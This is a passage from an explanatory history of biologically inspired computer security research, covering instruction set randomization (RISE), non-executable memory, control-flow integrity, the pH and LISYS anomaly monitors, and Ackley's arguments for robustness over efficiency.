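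Weiss and Barrantes found that RISE was vulnerable to attacks on the data it used, among other weaknesses. The designers had accepted some risk by keeping the emulator in the same memory space as the vulnerable program, because they judged complete separation safer but unacceptably slow. The emulator needed a store of unscrambled code in that space, which RISE protected by forbidding changes to it except during brief updates. The 2003 paper's claim that an attacker would find it extremely difficult to discover or use a key was therefore too strong for the prototype as a whole, even though the prototype withstood the Virginia attack.

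### Other languages

Programs also contain instructions in languages other than machine code, and attackers inject these as well. In 2003, Barrantes and colleagues named three conditions for using their method elsewhere:

1. The designer can tell code and data apart.
2. The designer knows every place that trusted code comes from.
3. The designer can add secret variations to all the trusted code without adding them to anything else.

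JavaScript in a web browser fails the second condition. Most of it comes from sites the user has never assessed, so the browser cannot easily decide which scripts should receive the secret encoding.

SQL, the language in which programs query databases, is a better candidate. A website's developers write its queries, while visitors should supply only values such as names and dates. The site could add a secret number to every SQL keyword in its queries, and a translator could remove the numbers before the queries reached the database. If a visitor entered a command in a form, its keywords would lack the number and the translator would reject it. Injected SQL would not turn into other valid commands, as injected x86 code can, so the problem of random code would largely disappear. Stephen Boyd and Angelos Keromytis proposed a randomized form of SQL in 2004. The University of Virginia results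 apply only to machine instructions, so they do not carry over directly to SQL.

### Non-executable memory and later designs

A simpler defence soon provided much of the same protection against injected machine code. An operating system can mark areas of memory that hold data as non-executable, and the processor will not run anything stored there. Injected code normally arrives as data, so the program stops at the first injected instruction. The 2005 RISE paper acknowledged that its approach was "functionally similar" to a PaX feature of this kind.

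In 2003, Barrantes and colleagues saw two advantages in RISE. It required no special hardware or operating system changes, and users could apply it to some programs and not others. That flexibility mattered for Java, whose runtime generates machine code and stores it in memory that a strict non-executable policy would block.

Hardware support soon weakened the case for instruction set randomization. AMD introduced its "no-execute" bit in 2003, and operating systems widely supported it from 2004, according to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a paper on language models with a short history of defences against buffer overflows. With this bit, the processor checks permissions as it runs, and a program needs neither an emulator nor a key. Programs that generate code can ask the operating system for executable memory. The same history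 lists address randomization, StackGuard's protection of return addresses and memory-safe languages among the defences that brought progress, but does not mention instruction set randomization.

A secret instruction set may still have one advantage. An attacker may use a program's existing functions to make an area of memory executable in order to run injected code there, but would still need the key.

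Attackers increasingly avoided injection by reusing code already in the program. As *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* explains, older forms of instruction set randomization cannot stop this, because the system correctly decrypts any trusted instruction that the attacker jumps to. Researchers therefore made correct decryption depend on how the program reached an instruction. *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017) describes one such system, SOFIA, which uses the current and previous positions in the program to decrypt each instruction, so a jump from an unexpected place produces an error. SOFIA also checks the integrity of each block of code so that not even one altered instruction runs. The survey gives the example of an insulin pump, where a single bad instruction could empty the tank into the patient.

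Hardware also reduced the slowdown. *Reviving Instruction Set Randomization* (2017) presents Polyglot, a version for a modified SPARC processor running Linux. It slowed a set of standard test programs by 4.6% and stopped real code-reuse attacks. The slowdown remained large on ordinary PC processors. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) describes a version built into microcode, the low-level instructions inside an x86 chip. Five examples took 2.5 times as long on average, and the design relied on other methods of software diversity to resist code reuse.

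Processor makers have mostly chosen another solution, and instruction set randomization appears to have remained a research technique. *CVA6-CFI* (2026) reports that Intel and ARM added dedicated instructions to keep programs on their intended paths, and that RISC-V, an open processor standard, recently adopted two similar extensions. One keeps a protected second copy of return addresses so the processor can detect changes to the originals. The other lets certain jumps land only at marked places. Neither extension makes the instruction set secret.

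## Why did the group want security to be distributed and adaptive?

Stack padding and RISE each protect a single program against a particular kind of attack. In the 2002 chapter *Computation in the Wild*, Forrest and colleagues gave a more general reason for building such defences. Software no longer ran in environments its designers controlled. Programs travelled across networks as applets, email attachments and viruses, ran alongside software nobody had tested them with, and broke when someone upgraded the operating system. Because designers could not foresee all these conditions, the group wanted each part of a system to handle some problems by itself.

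The group criticised the way engineers commonly build large systems. Programmers divide a system into modules so that people can understand each one almost separately, but when the system runs, each module usually depends on the others working perfectly. A compiler relies on its table of names being correct, and a process in a parallel program may wait forever for an answer from another process. One wrong or missing answer can stop the whole system. Engineers can make such failures rare inside one computer, but a large network has to keep working when some of its computers fail.

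The chapter lists seven principles taken from living systems:

- **Modularity:** build the system from parts that interact only in limited ways.
- **Autonomy:** let each part protect and repair itself.
- **Redundancy:** provide more than one way to do an important job.
- **Adaptability:** let parts change their behaviour as conditions change.
- **Distribution:** avoid a single point whose failure would bring down the whole system.
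- **Diversity:** make the parts differ, so that they do not all share one weakness.
- **Disposable components:** make parts small enough that the system can lose and replace them.

Forrest and colleagues used the Apache web server as a short example of several of these principles. In Apache, one long-lived process only starts and manages worker processes. Each worker answers a set number of page requests and then exits, even if nothing is wrong. If a worker crashes, the server carries on. The planned exits also limit the damage from slower faults. Suppose a bug makes a worker lose 10 kilobytes of memory on every request. After a million requests it would have lost about 10 gigabytes, but a worker that exits after 1,000 requests loses only 10 megabytes, which the operating system then recovers. The bug remains, but Forrest and colleagues accepted this because they thought that "survival is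 more important than the conventional strict definitions of correctness".

Apache is a poor example of diversity, however, because its workers run the same program, so an input that crashes one will probably crash the others. Replacing crashed workers can even help an attacker. The University of Virginia attack on RISE worked because the server kept starting new processes with the same key after each wrong guess.

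Anil Somayaji's pH, short for "process homeostasis", brought similar ideas into the Linux kernel. It monitors the system calls of every running program and delays a program's next calls in proportion to the number of recent anomalies. After a few odd calls, the delay is too short for a user to notice. A program that behaves very strangely slows down until the system's ordinary time limits end it. A false positive therefore does little harm, so pH can respond without human approval.

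### Limited trust in ccr

Ackley began building defences of this kind before he worked with Forrest. In ccr, his peer-to-peer system, each user ran a "world" on their own computer and had complete power there, but only a visitor's powers in other people's worlds. No central server controlled the worlds, so each had to protect itself. On his web page, Ackley calls the lessons of ccr "pivotal" to his later security work, though he adds that many of them have yet to appear in the literature.

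*Real artificial life* describes how a world extended trust gradually. At first it accepted messages of up to 128 bytes from a new connection, enough to exchange version numbers and set up encryption. If the other side sent anything longer, the world cut the connection. The limit then rose to 1 kilobyte and, after a completed greeting, to 100 kilobytes. Even then, the standard settings let a partner send only 2 kilobytes a second on average and request only 20 "work units" of processing a second.

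In Ackley's simulated flood, the sender produced about 500 kilobytes a second, 250 times the standard limit. The receiver left the excess unread, so the backlog grew in the sender's memory. Another safeguard, which sent "Are you alive?" messages at random intervals and timed the replies, eventually closed the connection.

These limits work the same way whether the cause is an attack, a bug or a user's mistake. But they slow down legitimate use, since a 100-kilobyte message takes 50 seconds at the standard rate. Soma-notes' *Game Engines 2021W Lecture 17* (2021) lists slowness as one of ccr's problems.

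### How LISYS worked

Steven Hofmeyr developed LISYS, the prototype network monitor, in his 1999 doctoral dissertation at UNM. Forrest and her co-authors used it to illustrate their principles. Hofmeyr designed it for local networks on which every computer sees every packet. LISYS examined only the packet that opens a connection, and described the connection in 49 bits:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
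| 8 | Which computer on the local network |
| 32 | Address of the other computer |
| 1 | Incoming or outgoing |
| 8 | Type of service, from the port number |

In LISYS, self was the set of connections that normally occurred. The system ignored what the computers sent each other after connecting, so it could not recognise an attack hidden inside an ordinary connection.

Each computer had its own detectors, which worked independently. LISYS made them by negative selection and compared them with connections using the r-contiguous-bits rule. In the first tests r was 10, so a detector matched any connection that agreed with it on ten consecutive bits. Such a run can begin at 40 positions in a 49-bit string, which gives two random strings about a 2% chance of matching. A few thousand detectors could therefore cover much of the space of 2^49 (about 563 trillion) possible strings.

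A detector went through several stages:

1. LISYS created it at random and exposed it to network traffic for a few days. If it matched any connection in that time, LISYS destroyed it.
2. A surviving detector counted its matches and raised an alarm only when the count passed a threshold. The count gradually fell back to zero, so an alarm required several similar connections close together.
3. A human operator had to confirm the alarm, or the detector died. Confirmed detectors became long-lived "memory" detectors that reacted more easily.
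4. Unconfirmed detectors also died at random, after about a week on average, and new ones took their place.

This turnover let LISYS adapt. If someone installed a new server, existing detectors might flag connections to it, but detectors trained after the change would not. An attacker could benefit in the same way, because any connections the attacker made during training would also become part of self.

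LISYS could also become more sensitive. When a detector made its first recent match, the threshold for the other detectors on the same computer temporarily dropped by one. This could help reveal a coordinated attack that produced only a few matches per detector.

The group considered autonomy LISYS's weakest point, since it depended on a person to confirm alarms and could not respond on its own. They suggested that pH could confirm the alarms instead, so that LISYS would respond only if pH also found a computer behaving abnormally.

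### Tests on six computers

In November 2001, the group recorded two weeks of normal traffic on an internal network of six computers, which reached the internet through a single Linux firewall. They then used Nessus, a security scanner, to generate three sets of attacks. Two of the sets included a port scan, which tries many of a computer's ports to find services that respond.

| Attacks | Result |
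|---|---|
| Denial of service, an attack on file transfer, and probes of the firewall and other services | Clear peaks in alarms soon after the denial-of-service and file-transfer attacks began |
| Two port scans, one stealthy and one noisy | Nothing detected in the first half; later peaks were about as high as in normal traffic, but closer together |
| Full port scan of several internal computers | Many alarms, with most peaks well above normal |

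LISYS also raised a few alarms during normal traffic. An operator who looked only at the height of the peaks would have missed the second group.

The version in these tests had no human confirmation, memory detectors or adjustable sensitivity. It ran as a single set of 6,000 detectors on one computer, which analysed the recordings afterwards. The group considered this almost equivalent to spreading the detectors across the network, because every computer would have seen the same packets. That assumption is reasonable for measuring detection, but the tests did not show whether LISYS would keep working if some computers failed.

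Most of the attacks probed for weaknesses without exploiting them. Forrest and her co-authors argued that a real attack would usually begin with a probe and then create more traffic, which would make it easier to detect. But an intruder who already knows of a weak service can connect to it directly, and one connection would probably not raise an alarm because the threshold in these tests was ten matches.

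### Different encodings on different computers

Negative selection can leave "holes", foreign patterns that no permitted detector can match. For example, if strings are four bits long, r = 3, and self consists of 0010 and 1011, a detector for 0011 must begin with 001 or end with 011. A detector that begins with 001 also matches 0010, and one that ends with 011 also matches 1011, so LISYS would destroy either one.

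Reordering the bits can remove the hole. If the fourth bit moves to second place, the self strings become 0001 and 1101, and the foreign string becomes 0101. The detector 0100 matches the foreign string on its first three bits but matches neither self string. LISYS therefore gave each computer its own random ordering of the 49 bits, so that one computer might detect a pattern that another missed.

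To test this, the group trained 100 sets of 5,000 detectors on the first 15,000 packets, each set with a different random ordering. The remaining normal traffic and the attacks contained 475 distinct patterns. Of these, 53 had already appeared in training, so no detector could match them. That left 396 attack patterns and 26 new but harmless ones.

| Encoding | Attack patterns flagged | New normal patterns flagged |
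|---|---|---|
| Original order | 334 of 396 (84%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| All 100 random orders together | 396 of 396 (100%) | 26 of 26 (100%) |

The combined detectors flagged all 422 patterns they could possibly flag. Flagging every connection that wasn't on a list of those seen in training would have given the same result. Combining the detectors eliminated the holes, but also any ability to tell a new attack from a new harmless connection.

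This happens because an alarm from any one set counts, so false positives accumulate along with correct detections. For example, if ten computers each had an independent 20% chance of flagging a harmless connection, at least one would flag it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Stack padding and RISE don't have this problem, because their variations aren't used to classify activity as normal or abnormal.

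Individually, almost all the random orders did better than the original, which was among the worst. The group could not fully explain this, but believed that the most useful bits were at the ends of the original string and misleading ones were in the middle. With r = 10, a middle bit belongs to ten of the 40 possible runs, while the first and last bits belong to only one each. Shuffling would tend to break up the misleading region and move useful bits inward.

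The group proposed keeping only the orders with few false positives and expected this to work much better, but they gave no results for such a selection and left the trade-off for future research. A fair test would need new traffic, because an order that did well by chance on these 26 harmless patterns might do worse on others. With so few patterns, each one changes the false-positive rate by almost four percentage points. The figures also count every match as a detection. With its usual thresholds, LISYS would raise fewer false alarms but might miss more attacks.

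### Should developers try to prove software secure?

In the 2003 RISE paper, Barrantes and colleagues wrote that "100% provable overall system security seems an ever more distant goal". They therefore recommended combining defences that work in different ways, even if some of them cover the same threats. *Computation in the Wild* had already given a reason to doubt proofs made in advance. Complex software is hard to predict even when nothing around it changes, and its surroundings change all the time.

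LISYS's errors are a good argument for proving properties of programs instead. A proof that a program never writes outside its buffers rules out every buffer overflow in it, including those nobody has discovered. The proof needs no alarm threshold and does not slow the program down. It is also much less work than proving a whole system secure. In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification.

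That proof took experts years, which helps explain why few developers have followed the example. But AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, so labour is becoming less of an obstacle. A program checks each step, so users do not have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The 2003 judgement that provable security was becoming more distant is therefore harder to defend today, at least for individual programs.

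The group's stronger reply is that a proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification omits the rule that only a file's owner may read it, a program can meet the specification and still let anyone read the file. A proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware and other software, and developers may have to revise it when they change the program.

Automated diversity would not supply the missing rule either, but a monitor such as pH or LISYS might detect the theft if it involved unusual system calls or network connections. Proof is therefore the better defence against errors that people can define precisely, such as buffer overflows, but adaptive monitoring is more useful against misuse that nobody thought to forbid.

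How much a system should favor survival over correctness also depends on its job. A web server can lose a page request without much harm, but a bank would not want its software to keep running if it was recording the wrong balances.

### Efficiency and robustness

In *Beyond efficiency* (2013), Ackley extended the argument from security to computing in general. He criticised "CEO" ("Correctness and Efficiency Only") software, whose designers assume that the hardware always works correctly. His example was sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards when 10% of the comparisons gave random answers. He measured error by adding up each card's distance from its proper place, with a maximum of 1,352. Over 1,000 decks, bubble sort, a slow method that repeatedly compares neighbouring cards, made smaller errors on average than two efficient methods, quick sort and merge sort. Its repeated comparisons corrected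 many mistakes, and its short moves limited the damage from the rest. The efficient methods became competitive when Ackley repeated each comparison six times and took the most common answer. But when the faulty component also repeated its previous answer half the time, bubble sort's error was nearly 90, compared with more than 550 for quick sort and 650 for merge sort. Even with six repetitions, both efficient methods had errors above 250.

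Ackley concluded that robustness requires redundancy, which efficiency removes. In 1997, he and his co-authors had wanted diversity to slow programs as little as possible. These positions can be reconciled because diversity does not require redundancy. Stack padding changes where a program keeps its data without repeating any work, so it can add little running time. Bubble sort is robust because it repeats much of its work. By 2013, Ackley was more willing to accept such repetition, and pointed out that many computers sit idle most of the time and could be checking their work. But repetition helps only if some of the answers are right. If an attacker made the component reverse every comparison, all three methods would put the deck in reverse order, with the maximum error of 1,352.
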